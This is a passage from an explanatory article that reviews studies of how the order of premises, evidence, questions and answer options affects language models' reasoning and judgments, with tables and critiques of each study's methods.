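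To see how much of this was chance, Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the original prompt a second time, and then changed one thing at a time. Both models answered without extended reasoning. The first figure in each cell is accuracy, and the second is agreement with the answers to the original prompt:

| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 93.4% / 96.4% | 95.0% / 93.7% |
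| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% / 92.6% | 93.6% / 91.1% |
| Half the premises reworded | 90.3% / 89.9% | 84.8% / 85.5% |
| All premises reworded | 84.1% / 80.2% | 82.4% / 81.4% |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% / 79.7% | 82.9% / 81.2% |

Reshuffling alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every premise lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Reshuffling the reworded premises made almost no difference. Order still had some effect on individual answers, since agreement was lower after a reshuffle than after an identical prompt, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 points for GPT-5.

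These figures are compatible with the 2024 results because they come from a different comparison. Jiang and Zhai's original premises are already in random order, so reshuffling them replaces one random order with another. If models did much better with the premises in order from the front of the line to the back, this experiment would not show it.

The puzzles can also be solved without following the chain of premises. The person at the front appears in only one premise, which places them in front of somebody else, so finding that premise is enough to answer the question. Premise order probably matters less for this kind of search than for a proof in which each step depends on the last.

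Wording had large effects elsewhere in the study too. When the same puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the originals fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of them, although "yes" was right for only half.

In a smaller experiment, Jiang and Zhai used if-then rules like those of Chen and colleagues but changed the wording instead of the order. One version of each problem wrote its rules as "If a and b, then c", and the other wrote them as "c holds whenever a and b hold". Across eight models, exactly one of the two versions was answered correctly in 18% to 32% of pairs. Jiang and Zhai did not repeat identical prompts in this experiment, so an unknown share of these differences is sampling noise.

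Order had a much larger effect when it gave away the answer. An earlier version of the puzzles mistakenly listed the names in the same order as the line. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on the original wording with those lists and 77.3% once the names were shuffled. A smaller Qwen model trained on the faulty puzzles scored at least 99% at every puzzle size, but only 62.3% on the original wording with shuffled names. It was reasonable to use the order of the names, since it carried information, but the puzzles no longer tested what they were meant to test.

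### Reasoning effort and larger problems

Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4, a newer model, at four levels of reasoning effort. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, its answers to the two versions agreed in 79.2% of pairs with no reasoning, 96.0% at low effort, 98.4% at medium and 99.4% at high. Some disagreement comes from sampling, and a later section covers how to correct for it. Without reasoning, answers to identical prompts agreed 90.3% of the time, so changing the version had a clear effect. At medium effort, answers to identical prompts agreed 98.8% of the time, so the changes in wording and order together account for only 0.4 points of disagreement.

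At high effort, agreement was only 67.0% on a separate set of puzzles with 2,048 people. The larger size may not be the only reason, because the second versions were also reworded differently. In puzzles with up to 1,024 people, the reworded premises were always the ones about the back of the line. In the larger set, each premise had an even chance of being reworded, so the two phrasings were mixed along the whole line.

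At high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the originals right and 65.0% of the second versions. Order can't account for this 29-point gap, because both versions had their premises in random order. The model did fairly well with 2,048 shuffled premises when they all used the same phrase, but it failed on many of the lines that mixed "in front of" with "behind".

Agreement alone would have been misleading for this set. At low effort, the answers agreed in 82.5% of pairs, more than at high effort, but many of the matching answers were wrong. Accuracy at low effort was only 64.5% on the originals and 53.0% on the second versions.

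Training helped less than the scores on the trained relations suggested. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on relations other than "in front of" and "behind", in some cases with both versions of each puzzle. The model reached 100% on the trained relations, but agreement between versions on "in front of" and "behind" stayed between 56.6% and 58.3%, about the same as before. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised this agreement from 57.3% to 73.3%. It also raised agreement on identical prompts from 64.8% to 93.7%, so a larger share of the remaining disagreement between versions came from the change of version.

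### When another order works better

The original order is not always the best one. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, on satisfiability problems. Each problem lists constraints like "either Ana is on the Red team or Ben is on the Blue team" and asks whether some assignment meets them all. A model that answers yes must also give such an assignment.

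Es-sebbani and colleagues built four types of problem and presented the constraints either in the order a program had generated them or in a random order. Order made a significant difference in all four types, and in one the random order was better. In that type, the constraints come in pairs that force two people onto the same team or onto opposite teams, and the generated order keeps each pair together. The researchers suggest that runs of related constraints lead a model to settle too early on a wrong structure. But they also read the models' reasoning and report that the models identified the pairs correctly in the generated order, which makes this explanation less convincing.

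In another type of problem, where a single constraint connects two otherwise separate groups, moving that constraint up or down the list had no significant effect. Es-sebbani and colleagues explain that the models often began by restating the constraints as an unordered set. Restating them this way may avoid some of the trouble Chen and colleagues saw in 2024, when models worked through the list in the order given.

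Reordering the premises can also remove a fallacy. Given the premises "She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic" and "She is quiet", many people conclude that she is clever, though she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever. According to one theory of human reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers, and use the second to choose the answer it matches. If "She is quiet" comes first, there are no alternatives yet for it to rule out.

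Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used this theory to generate 383 problems and gave them to 38 models. When a model committed the predicted fallacy on a problem, they reversed the order of the premises and tested it again. Depending on the model, this turned 20% to 88% of those fallacies into correct answers, including 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4.5. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

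The true effect is probably smaller than the reported percentages. They cover only problems a model first got wrong, and some of those errors would have disappeared if the same prompt had been run again. If a model commits a fallacy half the time on some problem, any change to the prompt will appear to remove the fallacy half the time, even if the change has no effect. Richardson and colleagues don't report rerunning the problems in the original order, which would show how often this happened. The percentages also don't count new fallacies that reversal may have caused. The theory makes the finding plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

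Reversing the premises had mixed results with rules that allow exceptions. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, unless we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reversed the two premises in three such patterns and tested 28 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. On the Tweety pattern, models usually did better with the more specific premise first when the prompt contained no worked examples, but often did better with the general rule first when it contained some.

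In a second pattern, where "a is not F" follows from "Fs are G" and "a is not G", putting the specific premise first helped the GPT-4o models and hurt GPT-4 Turbo. In the third, reversing the premises raised Code Llama 13B from 0% to about 80% correct. The correct answer was "yes" in all three patterns, so a jump like this could mean that the new order made the model more likely to answer "yes" without improving its reasoning.

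### Whether the effect has faded

In the 2024 experiment, Chen and colleagues moved whole rules in the if-then problems without rewording them, so wording can't explain the original effect there. Wording may explain part of the drop in accuracy on R-GSM, where moving a sentence could change what it seemed to mean. The logic problems are therefore better evidence that order itself mattered.

On some problems the effect has become negligible. At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on lines of up to 1,024 people with the premises in random order. Jiang and Zhai didn't test the natural order, but it could have raised the score by at most 0.1 points. The longest lines have far more premises than the 12 rules that GPT-4-turbo struggled with, but the shortcut makes the task easier. The satisfiability results show that order still affected some reasoning models in 2026, though those were open-weight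 models well behind the leading ones.

The effect could also persist in stronger models, but only on harder problems. GPT-4-turbo showed almost no effect with 4 rules and a large one with 12, and weaker models showed it on shorter proofs. This suggests that order matters most near the limit of a model's ability, which a stronger model would reach on harder problems. The failures on lines of 2,048 people are poor evidence for this, because they coincided with the change of wording. A better test would present the same sentences in proof order and in random order, using long proofs that have no shortcut and are hard enough that a current model fails on some of them.

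## The order of evidence and the moment a judgment is asked for

The probability that a defendant committed a crime can't be proved the way a conclusion can be proved from a set of rules, so two careful readers of the same case file may give different probabilities. But each reader should give the same probability whichever part of the file came first.

Bayes' rule makes order irrelevant here, as it did with coin tosses. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by a factor, which is the probability of that evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1, a fingerprint has a factor of 8 and an alibi has a factor of 1/4. The final odds are 2 to 1 in either order, which is a 67% probability of guilt.

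Pieces of evidence often overlap, which changes the factors but not the result. If two witnesses compared notes before testifying, whichever one a reader hears second adds less. For any two pieces of evidence A and B, and with G for guilt,

P(A | G) × P(B | A, G) = P(B | G) × P(A | B, G),

because both sides equal the probability of A and B together. The same is true with innocence in place of guilt, so order drops out of the final odds.

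### Guilt ratings with the evidence reversed

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified versions of real Polish criminal cases. Each case opens with the charges, followed by evidence suggesting guilt and evidence suggesting innocence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) and had to reply with the number alone.

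In half the conditions, the model read the whole case and gave one rating. In the other half, it gave an intermediate rating after the first part and a final rating after the second, in the same conversation. There were 720 trials per model, each in a fresh context with a randomly chosen case, order and number of ratings. Bessis and colleagues compared the results with 715 ratings that 120 people in Poland had given in an earlier experiment with the same cases. These participants included judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training.

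The table gives the average final ratings. The order effect is the rating with the incriminating part last minus the rating with the exonerating part last.

| Group | Ratings given | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
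| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all showed a recency effect, rating guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last. When they gave only one rating, the effect was larger in GPT-4o than in people and much smaller in GPT-5.2.

The 0.23 difference for GPT-5.2 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the table alone can't show that GPT-5.2 had any order effect when it gave one rating. The error is large because differences between cases account for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings, and random assignment gave each cell of the table a slightly different mix of cases. After removing the differences between cases with a statistical model, Bessis and colleagues found a clear order effect for GPT-5.2 across the two rating conditions together.

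Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to favor later statements from ordinary language, where later statements often update earlier ones or draw conclusions from them. That habit would make sense for many texts, but not here, because a program chose the order at random. Reversing the two parts also changes which one is next to the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of being close to the question. The researchers propose adding filler text to separate them.

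### What the intermediate rating changed

People's final ratings moved further towards the evidence they had just read if they had already given an intermediate rating. Giving one lowered the final rating by 0.54 points when the exonerating part came last and raised it by 0.39 points when the incriminating part came last. Earlier experiments with advertisements found the same pattern.

Being asked twice raised GPT-4o's final guilt ratings in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part came last. GPT-5.2's ratings barely changed when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part did.

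With a second rating, the order effect grew by 0.57 points for GPT-4o, 0.37 for GPT-5.2 and 0.93 for people, though the differences between these increases could be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in how the second rating shifted the overall level of their ratings.

Bessis and colleagues consider anchoring as one possible explanation, in which the final rating stays close to the earlier one. This fits only half of GPT-4o's results. After the incriminating part, the intermediate rating should be high, so anchoring would raise the final rating, and GPT-4o's did rise. After the exonerating part, the intermediate rating should be low, so anchoring would lower the final rating, but GPT-4o's rose by even more. People's ratings moved away from the anchor in both orders.

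Asking for an intermediate rating of guilt also splits the case over two messages and puts a reply between them. Either of these, rather than the act of judging guilt, could change the final rating. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this by asking a neutral question halfway through instead. If the final ratings still shifted, the extra step would be responsible rather than the early verdict.

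### Instructions to judge carefully

Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the case, and ran another 720 trials for each model and prompt. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert. The second told it to take its time and reason thoroughly, and the third also told it to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

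None of these prompts removed the order effect. In GPT-4o, the instruction to reason thoroughly reduced it by 0.32 points, about a fifth of its average size, while the expert prompt and the instruction to be ready to justify the rating made no reliable difference. In GPT-5.2, the expert and thorough-reasoning prompts did not detectably change the order effect, but the justification instruction increased it by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it.

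The prompts also did not remove the effect of the intermediate rating. Under every prompt, GPT-4o's final ratings were still higher when it had given an intermediate rating than when it had not. In GPT-5.2, the expert prompt widened this difference by 0.16 points and the justification prompt widened it by 0.23.

These results are weak evidence about models that reason in writing before they answer. Even when told to think carefully, the models had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in their reply. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning because a model might judge the first part of the evidence as it wrote, which would make giving one rating more like giving two.

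They also repeated the baseline at a temperature of 0.2. The average ratings for each combination of case, order and number of ratings correlated with the originals at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. This is a weak check for GPT-5.2 because the cases differ so much that the correlation would stay high even if the order effect changed considerably.

### Judging during the evidence or after it

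People weighing evidence can give more weight to what they saw first (primacy) or last (recency), as Hogarth and Einhorn found in classic work summarized in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Which effect appears may depend on whether people revise their opinion as the evidence comes in or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether the same is true of language models. Many models diverged from the human pattern, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors.

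In the legal study, GPT-5.2 had a smaller order effect than GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the trend across many models, but results from two OpenAI models on six cases can easily differ from such a trend. The legal study also measured something narrower, comparing one early rating with none, using two blocks of evidence that pointed in opposite directions.

In the legal cases, people and models both favored the latest evidence, with or without an intermediate rating, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that their biases are opposite. Both findings can be right if the direction of the bias depends on the task, as it depends on the model in other experiments. If so, the legal study is good evidence about these cases but tells us little about how people and models differ in general. The smaller effect it found in GPT-5.2 also does not support the claim that order effects are fading.

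### One strong result among ten

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models a hypothesis from biology, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The models read summaries of related experiments and estimated the probability that a further experiment would support the hypothesis.

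To test for order effects, Igoe and colleagues placed one strong, relevant result in favor of a hypothesis 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th in a list of ten results. The other nine were neutral and always came in the same order. The researchers repeated this with 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology.

They measured belief in decibans, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so adding 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10. The first-position bias is the belief when the strong result came first, minus the average belief for the other three positions. The last column converts this bias into percentage points for a model that would otherwise give a probability of 50%.

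| Model | First-position bias (decibans) | 95% interval | Shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | +1.2 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | −1.6 |
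| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | −1.6 |

Claude Opus 5 gave the strong result slightly less weight when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable first-position bias. Both models reasoned at high effort before answering. A shift of 1.6 percentage points would hardly matter for most purposes.

Igoe and colleagues made the Ibis0 models by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this task. The classifier version outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text. It made the most accurate forecasts of all the models tested but also had the largest order effect. As with premises, a model can score well on average and still be sensitive to order.

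Reasoning shifted the bias towards later positions by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and the trained version. The original had favored the first position, so the shift brought its bias closer to zero. The trained version had only a slight bias before reasoning, and the shift pushed it past zero to a somewhat larger bias the other way.

This measure compares the first position with an average, so the bias can be near zero even when order had an influence. A model could give extra weight to the 10th position and too little to the 4th and still score zero. Igoe and colleagues found that comparing only the first and last positions can also miss an order effect. In the version of Ibis0 that answered without reasoning, both positions were elevated by the same amount.

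This test was also easier than the legal one, since nothing in the list opposed the strong result. A closer match would show a supporting result and an equally strong opposing one in both orders. Igoe and colleagues did show such pairs in two of the three areas, but they were testing whether a pair's effect equaled the sum of its members' effects, so they averaged over the two orders to cancel any order effect. After averaging, the pair's effect differed from the sum by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.55 for Claude Opus 5.

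The good results of the two leading models show that a strong piece of evidence counted about the same wherever it appeared among irrelevant pieces, so they don't establish that the models would pass the guilt test.

### Evidence that arrives one point at a time

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared language models with a method that is order invariant by construction. The models saw a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and after each point predicted the curve's height elsewhere. Lei and Cooper revealed the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order.

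The comparison method was a Gaussian process, a standard statistical tool for fitting curves that also reports how uncertain it is at every location. In its simplest form, its prediction at a location x is

k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the observed heights, K lists how similar each pair of observed points is, and k(x) lists how similar each observed point is to x. Listing the points in another order rearranges all three in the same way, and the result doesn't change. A Gaussian process with fixed settings therefore always ends in the same state once it has all the points.

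Lei and Cooper report that language models could reach different final results when given the same points in different orders. The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, answered without step-by-step reasoning.

The models' confidence, measured by the probability of the tokens in their predictions, first fell and then recovered as data points arrived, while the Gaussian process became steadily more certain. The models' confidence reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first and later when the least informative points came first.

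Order effects show up only when the models have seen the same set of points, which in this design happens at the end of the sequence. Before then, a different path isn't by itself an order effect, because the models have different evidence. After three points, a model that has seen the three most informative ones should make different predictions from a model that has seen the three least informative. The dip in confidence is also odd, because each new point rules out some curves and restores none, so it should not leave a model less sure which curves remain possible. But the probability of the digits in a number is only a rough guide to that kind of uncertainty.

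Lei and Cooper also inserted a point that contradicted the rest. Accuracy dropped immediately, and it recovered least when the contradictory point came late, with few supporting points after it. This resembles the recency effect in the legal cases, where no later evidence offset the last item.

### Moral verdicts and the order of questions

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* found an order effect in the moral verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not in those of people. In the stories, a man and a woman do the same thing, such as carving a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete. Someone says that the man is more likely than the woman to be a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. The models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this was. Whether the story puts the man or the woman first should not affect these ratings.

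Order may not explain the whole effect. In a doctor version of the story from the same study, putting the woman first also changed the claim, from the man being more likely to be a doctor to the woman being less likely to be one. The two claims are logically equivalent, but the second may sound harsher. If the other stories also changed the claim, the wording could explain some of the difference.

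The study also varied when the model was asked for background facts. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and the model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It is then told that one of the two has performed surgery, and it estimates again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before these two estimates or after them.

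Both models almost always put the figure for nurses at 0%. If that is right, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, so the second estimate should be 100%. Claude gave 100% in all 210 conversations that asked about surgery rates first. When that question came last, its median estimate was 95%. GPT-4o also showed a large order effect, and people showed a smaller one. In a version with a pilot and a flight attendant, question order shifted the models' estimates but not people's.

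Asking about surgery rates first is the better order in this case. It gave Claude no new information, but it put a relevant belief into the context before the estimate that depended on it, and the estimate then agreed with the belief. In the other order, Claude estimated 95% and then said something that implied 100%. Averaging the estimates from the two orders would reduce the effect of order, but it would also mix coherent estimates with incoherent ones.

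### The source nearest the question

Evidence often comes from sources that disagree. For example, a chatbot user may suggest one answer while a document the system retrieved supports another. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

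A typical prompt contained the statements "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is department store, documents say", in either order, followed by the question and the options. The researchers varied which statements were present and which were correct. They estimated how much the odds of a right answer rose when the user's statement was correct, when the documents' statement was correct, and when the model already knew the answer, then expressed each of these influences as a share of their total. A user share of 20% means that the user's statement accounted for a fifth of that total, not that the model agreed with the user a fifth of the time.

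These are the median shares across the models:

| Questions | Statement nearest the question | User share | Document share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | User's | 29.1% | 21.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Document's | 19.9% | 35.8% |
| GSM8K | User's | 28.1% | 19.9% |
| GSM8K | Document's | 16.6% | 38.0% |

The statement right before the question had more influence. Averaged over both orders, documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, which suggests a preference for documents. But the effect of order was strong enough to reverse this preference in the medians. A study that used only one order would have overstated the preference if the document always came last, and could have found a preference for users if the user always came last.

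Position encodings or a tendency learned in training could explain this pattern. The causal mask doesn't, because it prevents the tokens in either statement from attending to the question, and on its own it favors earlier text.

The models might also read the later statement as a reply to the earlier one. A user who says "I assume" after a document has given a different answer could be disagreeing with it, and a document that follows a user's guess could be the result of checking that guess. Either reading would justify giving the later statement some extra weight. But if a system always inserts documents after the user's message, the order is the same for every question and is not evidence of which source is right.

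## The order of questions and of answer options

When a model answers a question in a conversation, its earlier answers are in the context, so the order of the questions can affect what it says. Pollsters see the same problem when they interview people.

### The Clinton and Gore poll

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents got the question about Clinton first, and the other half got the question about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, starts from this poll. These are the shares who answered "yes":

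| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points in the answers people gave first, but by only 3 points in the answers they gave second.

One number hardly moved. The probability that a respondent gave different answers about the two men was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The QQ equality is the rule that these two probabilities are the same. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B,

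P(answers differ | A first) = P(answers differ | B first).

QQ stands for "quantum question", because the rule follows from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. Psychologists found that the rule held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

A simple habit of repetition also satisfies the equality, as Kang proves. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Write u for the share who say "yes" to A when it comes first, and v for the same share for B. The probability of different answers is then

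(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v],

which stays the same when u and v trade places. Yet order still matters, because the share who say "yes" to B changes by r(u − v) when B comes second.

With r = 0.4, this habit predicts 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore in second place, very close to the poll. But it also predicts that 30% of respondents would answer the two questions differently, whichever came first, when only about 22% did. The formula assumes that opinions of the two men are otherwise unrelated, but people who trusted Clinton were probably more likely to trust Gore. Repetition fits other surveys poorly too. It predicts larger order effects when u and v are further apart, but in human data the correlation between that gap and the size of the order effect was only 0.04.

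The equality fails if people repeat a "yes" more often than a "no", or the reverse. If they repeated a "yes" 60% of the time and a "no" only 20% of the time, the poll's first-place figures imply that 34% of people would answer the two questions differently with Clinton first, and 26% with Gore first. The equality therefore tests what kind of order effect is present, but it can't show that there is none.

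### Answers too certain to compare

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys, including the Clinton and Gore pair. Three others copied survey pairs but changed the names, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown.

Kang asked the first question and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers from the model's prediction of the next token. Kang then wrote one of the answers into the conversation as the model's reply, asked the second question, and read the probabilities again. After doing the same with the other answer, Kang could calculate, without sampling any replies, how often each combination of answers would occur. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

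With a tolerance of 0.02, 13 pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it. These counts mean little because the model was nearly certain of most answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measured positions. When Kang told the model to answer as an average American of the survey year, it was still nearly certain in seven of the eight pairs tested.

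If every answer is certain, the probability that two answers differ can only be 0 or 1. The equality then holds when reversing the questions changes both answers or neither, and fails by the maximum amount when it changes one. The result depends only on how many answers change, so it can't distinguish repetition from other ways one answer might influence the next.

For one pair of questions, the model answered "yes" to both 39% of the time in one order and never in the other. Its two answers always matched, so the equality held despite a large order effect.

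The labels also affected the results. In 13 pairs the model had to reply A or B, and Kang ran each pair with the letters assigned both ways. For Clinton and Gore, the difference between the two probabilities in the equality was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average, +0.18, is not close to either.

A model may have good reason to be nearly certain of an answer, and an order effect that turns a 99% "yes" into a 99% "no" is easy to see. Near-certainty becomes a problem when a researcher treats the model's probabilities as shares of a population. A 57% share in a poll comes from many people who disagree, and one model's probabilities need not resemble such a split.

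This was a single small model, but newer ones can be similarly one-sided. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected moral judgments on up to 105 short stories from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models replied in a free sentence, 81% of the per-story average scores were at either end of the scale. When they chose between two lettered statements, 49% were. Each average comes from a small number of replies, so these scores don't show that the underlying probabilities were above 99%.

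### Question order in simulated surveys

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, giving each run a profile such as "Republican, owns a home". Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing on a scale from 1 to 4. One question placed the project 2 miles from the respondent's home and another placed it an eighth of a mile away, and the order of the two questions was random.

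People supported the nearby project less than the distant one, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this difference, with 0.242 averaged over both question orders. But the model's difference was 0.367 points smaller when the nearby project came first than when the distant one did. Since the two orders had equal numbers of runs, this implies a difference of about 0.06 with the nearby project first and 0.43 with the distant one first.

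Qwen 2.5 7B is a more extreme case. Moving the project closer changed its support by only 0.03 points averaged over both orders, but the effect differed by 0.90 points between the orders. Moving the project closer must therefore have raised support by more than 0.4 points in one order and lowered it by a similar amount in the other, so the small average does not show that distance had no effect.

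In the human sample, question order changed the gap between owners and renters by 0.036 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% interval ran up to 0.235, so people may also have shown an order effect. Cai and colleagues didn't test the difference between models and people directly. All eight models had 14 billion parameters or fewer and were well behind the current generation.

### Asking for the verdict first

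Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested question order on logic problems. Unlike opinion questions, these have right answers that a program can compute. The problems use general rules with exceptions, written with made-up words so that a model can't rely on facts about real birds or penguins from its training. Each turn adds one new fact, and the model then answers whether a certain statement follows, with "yes", "no" or "unknown" as the options. In many problems it also classifies the fact as strengthening the case for the statement, weakening it or having no effect.

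Sadhu and colleagues then reversed these two questions. Neither question changes the facts, so the right answers stay the same. The table covers turns on which the model had previously answered "yes" and the new fact weakened the case. It gives the share of these turns on which the model recognized the weakening:

| Model | Verdict asked first | Effect of the fact asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 26.4% |
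| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 80.3% | 41.4% |

A fifth model, Gemma-4-E4B, rose instead from 0% to 34.9%, but the 0% occurred because it didn't use the required words. Most models' verdicts also got worse when the question about the new fact came first.

One explanation is that giving a verdict makes a model assess the statement, which then helps it answer the second question. Similarly, in the hospital story in the previous section, asking for the surgery rates first made Claude's later estimate agree with them.

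The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table. Whether a turn counts depends on the model's previous answer, and reversing the questions can change that answer, so the two columns may cover somewhat different turns. A comparison on a fixed set of turns, with the same earlier replies written into both versions, would avoid this.

### Agreeing to an argument one premise at a time

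Suppose a user wants to know whether a model accepts this argument:

1. If we can prevent something very bad at little cost, we ought to.
2. A child's death from malaria is very bad.
3. You can prevent such a death at little cost by donating.
4. So you ought to donate.

The user can send all four lines at once and ask about the conclusion, or send the premises one at a time, asking "Do you agree?" after each, and send the conclusion last.

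In both formats the premises come before the conclusion, so the causal mask prevents the model from using the conclusion when it processes them. In the second format, the conversation also contains three replies the model wrote before the conclusion appeared. If all three were "yes", rejecting the conclusion would contradict them. In ordinary text, people who have accepted the premises usually accept the conclusion too or explain what they take back, and a model trained on such text may continue the same way.

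A model that sees the whole argument can also reason backwards. It may find the conclusion implausible, look for the weakest premise, and decide that the argument relies too heavily on "little cost" in the first line. A model that has already agreed to that line can still do this, but it has to retract its agreement.

Asking for a plain "yes" also discards information about the model's uncertainty. If a model gives each of five premises a probability of 90%, it can reasonably answer "yes" to every one. But the probability that all five are true is only 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the premises are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they aren't. The conversation history contains five unqualified agreements, so a later reply that relies on them may treat the conclusion as nearly certain.

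Taking an argument step by step could also improve the final judgment. People often judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, and a model may do the same. Hiding the conclusion until the end makes the model assess each premise on its merits. So if the two formats produce different verdicts, we can't assume that the one given after seeing the whole argument at once is better.

DERELAB resembles the step-by-step format, since the model receives facts one at a time and gives a verdict after each. Some models usually kept an earlier "yes" even when a new fact defeated the statement. In the problems with default rules, GPT-5.1 correctly revised its answer in only 3.5% of such cases. Qwen3-32B without reasoning was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its earlier "yes" than on facts that defeated it. With reasoning, the gap was under 1 point.

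These results fit the idea that earlier agreement makes a model keep its position, and they suggest that reasoning can counteract this effect. But Sadhu and colleagues didn't give the models all the facts in one message for comparison. A model that handles exceptions badly would fail on defeating facts even if it hadn't already committed to an answer. Also, in DERELAB the model keeps answering the same question, whereas in a stepwise argument it agrees to several different statements and then judges a new one.

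Kang's method could separate these possibilities. A researcher could write "yes", "no" or a neutral "noted" after each premise, keep everything else fixed, and measure the probability that the model accepts the conclusion. If "yes" and "noted" produced the same probability, prior agreement would not be the cause, and any remaining difference from the one-message version would have to come from the division into turns or the added text. The same question remains open for the intermediate guilt ratings in the legal study.

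### An option's place and its label

A model shows position bias when it prefers an option because of its place in the list. In a multiple-choice test, the first option is usually also labeled A, so a model that picks it too often may favor first place, the letter A, or both. Swapping the contents of A and B, as Kang does, doesn't separate the two preferences, because each answer changes both its place and its letter.

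Four lists are enough to tell them apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model chooses Paris over Rome at these rates:

| List | Place of Paris | Letter of Paris | Chooses Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Paris, B. Rome | First | A | 80% |
| B. Rome, A. Paris | Second | A | 76% |
| A. Rome, B. Paris | Second | B | 60% |
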